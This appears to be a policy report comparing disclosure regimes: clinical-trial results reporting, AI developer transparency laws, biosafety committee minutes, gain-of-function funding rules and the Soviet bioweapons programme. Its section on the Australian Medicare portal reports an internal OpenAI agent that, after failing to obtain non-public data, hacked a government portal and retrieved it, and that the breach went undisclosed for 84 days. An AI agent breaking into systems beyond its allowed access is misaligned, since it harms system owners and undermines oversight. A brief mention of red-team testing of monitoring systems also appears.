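### How many trials reported on time

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre searched the whole registry of more than 316,000 trials and found 4,209 whose results were due under the new rules by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these on time (40.9%) and 2,686 in total, on time or late (63.8%), which left 1,523 with no results. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

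Sponsors with many registered trials reported on time far more often than those with few, so experience seemed to matter a great deal. After adjusting for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. This pattern looks more like poor administration than concealment. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as one would expect if they sometimes bury bad results. The study did not examine motives.

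Reporting of trial results has improved somewhat since then. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that in April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no results for 29.6% of trials. The 2019 figure was 36.2%, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of trial.

### Fines that nobody pays

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial, so a year's delay could cost over $3.65 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that with strict enforcement, the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019. By 2026 the estimate had passed $120 billion, according to The Good Men Project, and the FDA still had not imposed any fines.

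The FDA prefers warnings. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reported in spring 2026 that the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. Two more formal notices followed in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). A sponsor has 30 days to fix the problem after a formal notice. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of these notices shows a response letter for all six sent from 2021 to 2024, dated about four to ten months after the notice. Formal notices therefore seem to get attention even without a fine, but ten are too few to do much about thousands of missing trials.

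Outsiders have done some of the regulator's work. Researchers at the University of Oxford run a public tracker, the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices after a campaign group petitioned it, but refused to start imposing fines.

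On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed reminders about missing results to about 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. Some evidence suggests this could work. Europe's drug regulator had earlier sent similar reminders, with no legal power to enforce them, and reporting rose substantially. According to Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*, it rose most in countries whose national regulators also sent reminders. This evidence lacks a proper control group, and reminders are more likely to prompt a sponsor who forgot than one with something to hide. Till Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED, predicted that the American emails would lead sponsors to report hundreds of missing results, but DeVito worried that the emails might be a one-off.

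### AI developers' record so far

AI has no equivalent of the trial registry, so the public cannot calculate how often developers comply. California keeps developers' summaries of internal risk confidential, and its first combined report on incidents is not due until 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is the most prominent enforcement case so far, but its claims are still unproven.

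Developers publish safety reports, such as OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, but their record before the laws took effect was mixed. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models, but some people argued that the promise set no deadline.

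SB 53 removes that excuse by requiring the report no later than the release. But it applies only to models above the computing threshold, and developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether a missing report was required. Outsiders had the same problem with clinical trials until the 2017 rules let anyone determine from the registry whether a trial was covered.

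*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on how much they publish about their main AI models. It is a useful baseline because it appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and computing. The fall partly reflects new questions and newly added companies, so it overstates how much any one developer changed.

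Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the Index team wrote the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they scored on average about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they build their models. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. A model that stays in-house has no customers, and the Index does not score it.

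### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not learn of it for 12 weeks. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency. It then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

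| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency first notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
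| 24 September | Australia announces the breach |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that 84 days passed between the breach and the email. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and after it found out, it took another 30 to tell the Australians. It attributed the 30-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia needed only four days to confirm the flaw once its staff noticed the email. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and another nine days passed before the message reached the prime minister's office.

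The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

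A strict deadline would have shortened the delay. Counting from 11 August, California's 15-day limit would have expired on 26 August, and the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will use would have expired on 14 August. But the breach injured nobody, so it probably would not have been reportable in any of the three states. Even if it had been, the report would have gone to state officials, who would then have had to tell Australia.

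A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have applied during the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach because it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. It deserves credit for looking, since a company that never checks its records has nothing to report and misses no deadline. An incident law would work better if it also required developers to search for incidents regularly.

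### Which rules produced compliance

The three records differ on the features that seem to matter most:

| Feature | Toxics Release Inventory | US trial registry | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Pounds of each chemical | Standard entries and results tables | Each developer designs its own framework and tests |
| Trigger | End of each year | First patient, then a year after the main outcome | Release of a model; regular summaries of internal risk |
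| Public list of defaulters | None built into the inventory | Yes, from outside researchers and partly from the FDA | None |
| Penalties | EPA fines some plants that don't file | No fines | Too early to judge |

A fixed reporting format has the best support. Investors and journalists could react to the toxics figures because every plant reported the same quantities. AI companies, by contrast, choose their own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* compared the results for seven earlier models to the grades of students who had all taken different exams. Even with a fixed format, though, a plant can still choose a convenient way to estimate its emissions.

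Outsiders can find missing trials because disclosure is required when work starts. The closest equivalent in AI is the EU's advance notice of large models, which only the European Commission sees. A public version could give only the developer's name, a date and a serial number, so that people would know to ask if they heard nothing more about a model. Competitors would also learn that a large training run was coming, though they often guess that already.

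The trial record gives only limited support for fines. It shows that people ignore a penalty the regulator never uses, but nobody has seen what would happen if the FDA fined sponsors regularly. Europe's reminders raised reporting without any penalty. It probably makes sense to send reminders to everyone first, then name those who still don't report, and then fine those who hold out. Naming them is easy for trials, but under the AI laws only the authorities know who has missed a confidential filing.

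California could settle whether developers comply, without revealing any secrets. If 12 large developers each owed four summaries a year, the state could publish how many of the 48 arrived on time and which companies were late. New York's public list of registered developers will make it easier to see who should be filing in 2027.

Finding out whether the laws change conduct is harder and requires a measure that doesn't come from the developers, like the air monitors used for lead. David Rein attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems as an outside tester, and testers could do the same at every large developer each year to see whether the systems improve. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue could serve as a rough comparison group, since most of the state duties don't apply to them. Regulators could also record how often victims or journalists discover an incident before the developer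 reports it. If that happened often, it would mean developers were failing to look for incidents or to report them.

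## What public review of dangerous biology achieved and risked

Biologists opened risky experiments to outside review almost 50 years before the first AI disclosure laws took effect. Public review helped genetic engineering win acceptance in the 1970s, and nobody has traced an epidemic or an attack to the information it released. But universities often withheld safety records they were supposed to share, and in 2012 a plan to show sensitive results only to approved scientists failed before anyone could use it.

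### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University developed a way to insert foreign DNA into bacteria. Scientists call the combined DNA recombinant DNA. In 1974 a panel of prominent scientists chaired by Berg warned in the journal *Science* that some recombinant DNA might be hazardous. One of their fears, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), was that bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics would escape. The panel asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could discuss them.

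In 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists to withhold their results, whereas Berg's panel asked biologists to stop certain experiments and publicly explained why. An academic who ignored the panel's request would have gained little, because they could not claim credit for an experiment without publishing it and revealing what they had done. This pressure would not have worked on an army or a company that never meant to publish, and the pause did not affect the Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme.

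The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most of the roughly 150 participants were senior scientists, and a few were lawyers and public officials. Some people had wanted laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to attend. Journalists could watch but agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The participants decided that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the likely danger, and that the most dangerous ones should wait.

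The public could therefore read about the decision but had no part in it. Undark quotes the historian Susan Wright, who wrote that "the goal was self-governance", and notes that the official summary of the meeting did not contain the word "regulation".

### The NIH committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 and issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that they also required every institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research to set up its own biosafety committee. The national committee discussed the most sensitive proposals in open meetings, and in 1978 the government gave more of the committee's seats to people from outside the field.

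Over the next few years, evidence suggested that most recombinant DNA experiments were much safer than Berg's panel had feared, and NIH relaxed its rules. Public meetings probably made the looser rules easier to accept, since critics could hear the evidence and object. But nobody can tell how many accidents the committee prevented, because the danger turned out to be smaller than expected.

The NIH guidelines never became law. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed giving an independent commission the power to regulate genetic engineering, but scientific organizations campaigned successfully against his bill. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* attributes the failure of this and other federal bills partly to the success of NIH's own system. NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that breaks the guidelines, which cover all recombinant DNA work there, whoever pays for it. A company that takes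 no federal money can ignore them unless a local law applies.

NIH later abolished the committee. Its successor first met in December 2019, according to *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020). The United States lost its highest-level public forum on genetic engineering experiments just before the Covid-19 pandemic made laboratory accidents a national controversy.

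### Cambridge's citizen review board

The first serious public challenge to this system came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a new virus and genetics laboratory. At a packed hearing in 1976, city councillor David Clem complained that NIH had "a vested interest" in the research it was supposed to police. The council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a residents' group, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to advise it.

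None of the board's members worked on recombinant DNA. Daniel Hayes, who ran a heating-oil business, chaired it. The other members included a nurse, a nun, a doctor, an engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University. They studied the NIH guidelines, visited laboratories, questioned scientists for and against the research, and staged a debate between the two sides.

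In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards and a city committee to oversee it. The council passed an ordinance the following month.

The Cambridge review is good evidence that people without specialist training can reach a sensible decision about dangerous research within months. Scientists had worried that a frightened public would ban the work, but the board did not. Its task was easier than reviewing an AI company today, though, because the main facts were already public and scientists on both sides were free to testify. The board also only had to decide whether one kind of research should proceed in one city.

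Cambridge's rules still apply to anyone who works with recombinant DNA in the city, including companies with no federal funding. The city later became a major biotechnology centre, so the rules evidently did not keep companies away. Few other cities copied the rules.

Neighbouring Boston did so after a long dispute over a Boston University laboratory that studies Ebola and other deadly viruses. An independent city committee must approve all research at biosafety level 3, which covers germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and level 4, the highest, which covers the most dangerous germs. The university also posts all its biosafety committee's minutes online. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance there, told Undark that the local rules slow research and do not necessarily make anyone safer. Her employer has to follow those rules, but the city council also appears to have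 found little to object to, since by 2022 it had never used its power to raise concerns about the riskiest projects.

### Whether outsiders could get the minutes

In most of the United States, outsiders depend on the local biosafety committees that NIH requires. Each has at least five members, including two from outside the institution who represent the local community. For decades, the committees had to give their minutes to anyone who asked, so in theory a resident could find out what a nearby laboratory was doing and whether anyone had objected.

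In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog group, asked 390 biosafety committees for their minutes. Many refused, and some did not seem to be meeting at all. He recalled that Utah State University, a centre for research on potential biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting. NIH's biotechnology office investigated his complaints. It thought many universities had simply misunderstood broadly written guidelines, according to a 2005 article that GMWatch reposted as *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities*.

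Hammond then tested whether the minutes showed committees doing their job. In 2006 he asked every registered committee for three years of minutes. He chose 100 institutions that replied and had laboratories at level 3 or above, then compared their minutes with public lists of federal grants. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, reported that he could confirm a local review of every relevant grant at only two of the 100.

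That figure makes the committees look slightly worse than they were, because 32 of the institutions had no grants that seemed to need such a laboratory. Of the other 68, two (3%) had minutes showing a review of every relevant grant, and 27 (40%) had minutes showing no reviews of relevant grants. Some committees may have reviewed projects without recording them properly, since 73% did not routinely name the organisms involved. The survey therefore shows that outsiders could not check most of these committees, but it does not measure how many dangerous projects went ahead without review.

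Other evidence suggests that the problem went beyond poor records. Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions admitted that they had no formal process for ensuring that the committee saw the experiments it was supposed to review. Around 2007, NIH found that the committee at Virginia Tech was not working properly and made it reassess all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, said that researchers there had been used to "rubber-stamping".

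Undark repeated the test on a small scale in October 2021 by asking eight New York-area institutions for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Six weeks later, none had supplied minutes. Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after almost five months.

The meetings themselves were more encouraging. Undark's reporter observed three and found that members discussed the research in detail. At Columbia University, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study two dangerous coronaviruses had adequate procedures for keeping them apart. But this member had experience in clinical research, and Undark found that scientists or biosafety experts often fill the "community" seats.

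Institutions have some good reasons for caution. Activists have threatened virologists, and a laboratory's location could help a thief. Hammond accepted that institutions should remove room numbers and details of security systems. After more than 1,000 requests for records, he believed that removing these was enough and that many institutions cut far more. Private institutions can be even harder to examine because freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover them. Campaigners have used those laws to get minutes from institutions that are covered, including those collected in U.S. Right to Know's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*.

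NIH could have found many of these problems itself, but an official told Undark that the agency does not audit the committees because that "isn't really our role as a funder". The molecular biologist Richard Ebright argues that an independent agency should enforce biosafety rules, since institutions have a conflict of interest when they review their own projects. The record supports him, because outsiders requesting minutes were doing much of the checking, and a committee could block their checks by not replying.

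### Minutes go online

In 2025, NIH ended the need to request committee minutes. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) requires institutions to post the approved minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, after making any permitted redactions. NIH also said it would publish the names and roles of all committee members.

UMBC's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes from Quarterly Meeting* (2025) is an early example. The committee at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, listed the members who attended in July 2025 and recorded that one earlier project was still awaiting approval because of a facilities requirement. It also recorded that someone came to the meeting with concerns about safety training, but removed the person's name. This redaction is reasonable because the concern matters more to readers than who raised it.

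In January 2026 another committee, at Main Line Health, a hospital group near Philadelphia, decided to use initials instead of names in its minutes to make its members harder to identify. Main Line Health's *IBC meeting minutes* (2026) give safety as the reason and add that the group's website has no list of members that readers could use to match comments to people. If NIH publishes its own list of members as planned, anyone will be able to match the initials to names. The initials therefore give members little protection and make the minutes harder to follow.

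NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the 1976 guidelines with a policy that would cover disease-causing organisms and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. The policy would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution with NIH funding, whoever paid for the project. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

The draft would make accidents much more visible. The public must now file freedom-of-information requests to see the accident reports that institutions send to NIH. NIH (2026) proposes that institutions post all their accident reports online, including reports of minor accidents that they would no longer have to send to NIH. All institutions would use shared templates, one for these reports and one for minutes, so readers could compare institutions as they can compare factories in the Toxics Release Inventory.

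In return, committees could let one member or a small group approve some lower-risk research. Current rules forbid this kind of approval. It would leave the full committee more time for dangerous projects, but the public would have less discussion to read, and someone would have to sort projects correctly by risk at the start.

### The dispute over two bird flu papers

Local committees review how safely a laboratory works, but they were not designed to decide whether it should publish its results. In 2011, nobody else had a good procedure for deciding that either.

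That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. Scientists study flu in ferrets because ferrets catch it much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. NIH had helped fund both projects. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, to read the papers before *Science* and *Nature* published them.

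In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members feared that a terrorist or a careless laboratory could start a pandemic, and they thought even a small chance of this outweighed the benefits of full publication. Early in 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause this type of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

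Supporters of full publication replied that health officials in countries with bird flu needed the details to recognize a dangerous strain early. They also thought it was too late for secrecy, because Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011 and other scientists had already read the drafts.

The board's advice relied on giving the full papers to vetted scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them, but no system for this existed. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, who would store the papers, and how to punish a recipient who passed them on. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, where the participants, mostly flu experts, concluded that nobody could settle these questions quickly. They favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

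National laws added to the confusion. The Dutch government decided that European export controls applied to Fouchier's paper, so he needed a licence to send it abroad. According to *H5N1*, a later account of the board's work, the government made this decision before the board had reviewed the revised papers.

On 30 March 2012 the board changed its advice, voting unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Members said the new versions explained the risks more clearly and that they had heard new evidence of public health benefits. The government had also just introduced a policy for identifying such research earlier. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been organized to favor publication. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

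The board's members had promised confidentiality, so they could not correct leaks or answer critics who had never read the papers. *H5N1* concludes that this secrecy damaged the board's credibility and that the board never found a satisfactory balance between openness and security. It recommends replacing the board with an independent presidential commission.

No misuse of either paper has come to light since 2012, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If publication had created a 1% chance of misuse each year, the chance of 14 years without any would have been 87%. With a 10% annual chance, it would have been 23%. The lack of known misuse is therefore evidence against the highest risk estimates, but it is compatible with a risk that most people would find unacceptable for a pandemic.

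The clearer lesson is that a system for vetted access has to be prepared before it is needed. The board rejected vetted access because no such system existed, not because approved readers had leaked the papers. By contrast, the EU's rules on data from online platforms set out in advance how vetted access works. A similar system for biology would need agreement between governments and would have to be in place before the next difficult paper arrived.

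### Reviewing research before funding it

The bird flu dispute also showed that the end of a project is a bad time to discover that it is dangerous, because the only choice left is whether to publish. The US government gradually moved its review to when it decides what to fund.

In the summer of 2014, several accidents at federal laboratories became public, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. That October the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous to people. During the pause, the biosecurity board debated new rules in open meetings, and NIH paid for a long public study of the risks and benefits.

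The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a framework under which a panel of officials would review each of these projects before the department funded it. The public did not know who sat on the panel or how it reached its decisions. In 2018 the panel approved further work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, and most people found out when *Science* reported it in February 2019.

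The department argued that the reviews contained confidential details of grant proposals. Two critics of the research, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, replied that the public would bear the risk of a pandemic and deserved to know why officials thought the experiments were worth that risk. Confidentiality could justify hiding parts of a proposal, but it does not explain why the reviewers had to be anonymous. Without their names, outsiders could not check them for conflicts of interest.

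A broader policy, issued in May 2024, covered more pathogens and was due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, just before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for the policy to be replaced. The order gave the White House science office 180 days to develop and implement a strategy for tracking dangerous research that receives no federal funding, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new restrictions had passed by September. Scientists waited until July 2026 for the replacement policy.

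### The 2026 policy and what it leaves out

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition includes experiments that make an organism more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the results could have serious consequences for society. A new independent body must review projects that might fall into this category before an agency can fund them.

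The new body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, which fixes the most obvious fault of the 2017 framework. It must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out information that could endanger security or reveal business secrets. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the body. NIH told researchers in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that work identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had its own requirements ready.

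The system still relies on scientists to classify their own projects. Each lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions, and an institutional official certifies the statement. The funding agency checks these statements, and the review body may audit up to 25% of those that report no concern. Even at 25%, three out of four false statements would escape the audit in a given year. The ban also gives researchers a stronger reason to describe a borderline project as harmless, since an honest answer could now end its funding. A researcher or institution that makes a false statement can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding, a serious penalty for a university but much less so for a company that doesn't need the money.

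The rules weaken as federal money becomes less important:

| Type of work | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federally funded project | No funding if it is dangerous; independent review if it might be |
| Privately funded project at an institution with federal life sciences funding | The institution assesses the project and reports dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main funding agency each year |
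| Project at an institution without federal funding | Voluntary oversight, though refusing may affect future eligibility for funding |
| Purely computational design | No ban, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern |

The public may learn nothing about the privately funded projects. Institutions report them to an agency, which can treat the information as a business secret and pass it to the White House. Other laws cover some of this work. Anyone in the United States who handles listed pathogens needs federal approval, and cities such as Cambridge apply their own rules to private companies. But a company outside those cities could avoid both the ban and the review if it used its own money to work on an unlisted organism.

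The government acknowledges in its policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation, and says a working group will explore the options. The executive order's deadline for a strategy on privately funded research had passed more than eight months earlier.

Scientists disagree about the ban. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that its broad definitions will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and thinks it would bar experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such experiments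 help prevent pandemics. A better public record of what the research has achieved in the fourteen years since the bird flu papers appeared would help settle that question.

### Warning about mirror life before anyone could make it

The policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous research. Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread widely if they escaped. The group advised scientists not to make mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work. Several members, including Adamala, had once hoped to create mirror cells.

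Nobody could make a mirror bacterium in 2024, and the group expected the first to be at least a decade away. Unlike the bird flu board, it could therefore describe the danger without publishing a working method, and ask scientists to stop before anyone had a result to publish or a career that depended on the research. It did not ask for a ban on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

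The warning still carried a risk, because a malicious government or group that had never heard of mirror bacteria could now read about them. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. But making mirror bacteria would probably take years of work by highly skilled scientists, who would be much easier to dissuade if they understood the danger. Private warnings might have reached the scientists already in the field but would not have reached students choosing their first project or officials deciding what to fund. Publication looks like the right choice, mainly because the warning was useful immediately and an attacker could do very little with it.

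It is too early to say whether the warning has prevented anything, but it quickly influenced the debate, and within 20 months the US government had barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson believes many of the group wanted this. The scientists had an easier task than Berg's panel in 1974, whose colleagues were eager to start using a technique that already worked. A privately funded laboratory in the United States could still try to make mirror bacteria without breaking the 2026 policy, which would not require it to tell the public.

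## Whether disclosure rules drive work into hiding

If American law did require private laboratories to report work on mirror bacteria, some might hide it instead. Opponents of disclosure duties often predict this, and they tend to cite a famous secret project as proof. But a secret project can support three different claims:

- Hidden work existed despite a rule. One exposed project proves this.
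- The rule caused the hiding. This needs evidence that the people involved would otherwise have worked openly.
- The rule made the hidden work worse, for example larger or less careful than it would have been.

The earlier calculation of when people benefit from hiding a project shows how burdensome disclosure requirements could lead them to do so, but not how often this happens. Past cases give some evidence of this, but they include only projects that someone eventually exposed. Nobody can count the dangerous projects that people dropped because they would have had to report them.

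### Biopreparat and the treaty that banned it

The Soviet germ-weapons programme is the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its own offensive programme, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. Governments signed the BWC in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

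Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that the government created in 1974. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran 40 to 50 sites between them. At least seven or eight plants were on standby for wartime, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

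In April 1979, the West got a strong hint of secret Soviet military work when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and nobody outside the country had a right to investigate on site. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. American and Russian researchers later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

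Defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, reached Britain in October 1989 and described an effort about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, confirmed Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992. Between the two defections, American and British officials asked Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to shut the programme down. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about it while he was denying it. Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year.

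The Soviet programme was hidden work that existed despite a ban, but a disclosure rule cannot have caused the hiding. The Biological Weapons Convention's members did not agree on any declarations until 1986, and the programme had been secret for decades before that. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates it to about 1928. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to use germ weapons against an aggressor. Other Soviet leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, since they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. The ban did add a reason for secrecy, because admitting the programme after 1975 also meant admitting a treaty violation. That helps to explain Gorbachev's denials, but the programme would probably have been secret anyway.

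It is harder to tell whether the treaty made the programme worse, because the papers on the original decision are still classified. Zilinskas looks for the programme's causes in the threats Soviet leaders perceived, how they chose weapons, and the backwardness of Soviet biology. Biologists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country found that military arguments worked. None of these causes depends on the treaty. A secret arsenal may have looked more valuable once rivals had destroyed theirs, but that would be an effect of the ban, not of any duty to disclose.

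American deception is another possible cause. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its germ-weapons programme, and they stopped in 1971. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The history he had published with Zilinskas two years earlier was less certain. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes its suggestion that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes the book as finding that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets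 already held. If the deception did have an effect, it was through a false hint of hidden work, which credible American disclosure might have corrected.

Openness has also helped a hidden project that already existed. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet programme learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in America's wartime germ-weapons research, and from technical details of American weapons that the Pentagon carelessly released in 1962 and 1972. This is a reason to withhold weapon designs, but a list of sites and programmes would have helped Soviet scientists much less.

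Exposure did not end the secrecy completely. Russia promised in September 1992 to let British and American visitors into its military biological sites, but talks on how to arrange the visits had collapsed by 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Fifteen diplomatic complaints had failed to open the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, but these did open because American and European programmes were paying to convert them to civilian work.

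### Declarations that nobody checks

The BWC's members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year. BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) describes what these declarations cover:

- laboratories and national biodefence programmes
- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins
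- efforts to encourage scientists to publish their results
- relevant laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive programmes
- vaccine factories

Each government is supposed to report on the previous calendar year by 15 April. But the duty is political rather than legal, and members disagree about whether they have to take part (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, *BWC confidence-building measures*, 2024). Fewer than half of them reported in any year before 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counted 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members (57%) had reported.

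Most of the declarations go only to other governments. Shearer and colleagues found that the public could read 31 of those submitted in 2023. No international body is responsible for analysing the declarations, and nobody visits laboratories to check them. The treaty's support unit has four posts and mainly handles administration. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the declarations contain too little detail to judge whether a country is obeying the treaty.

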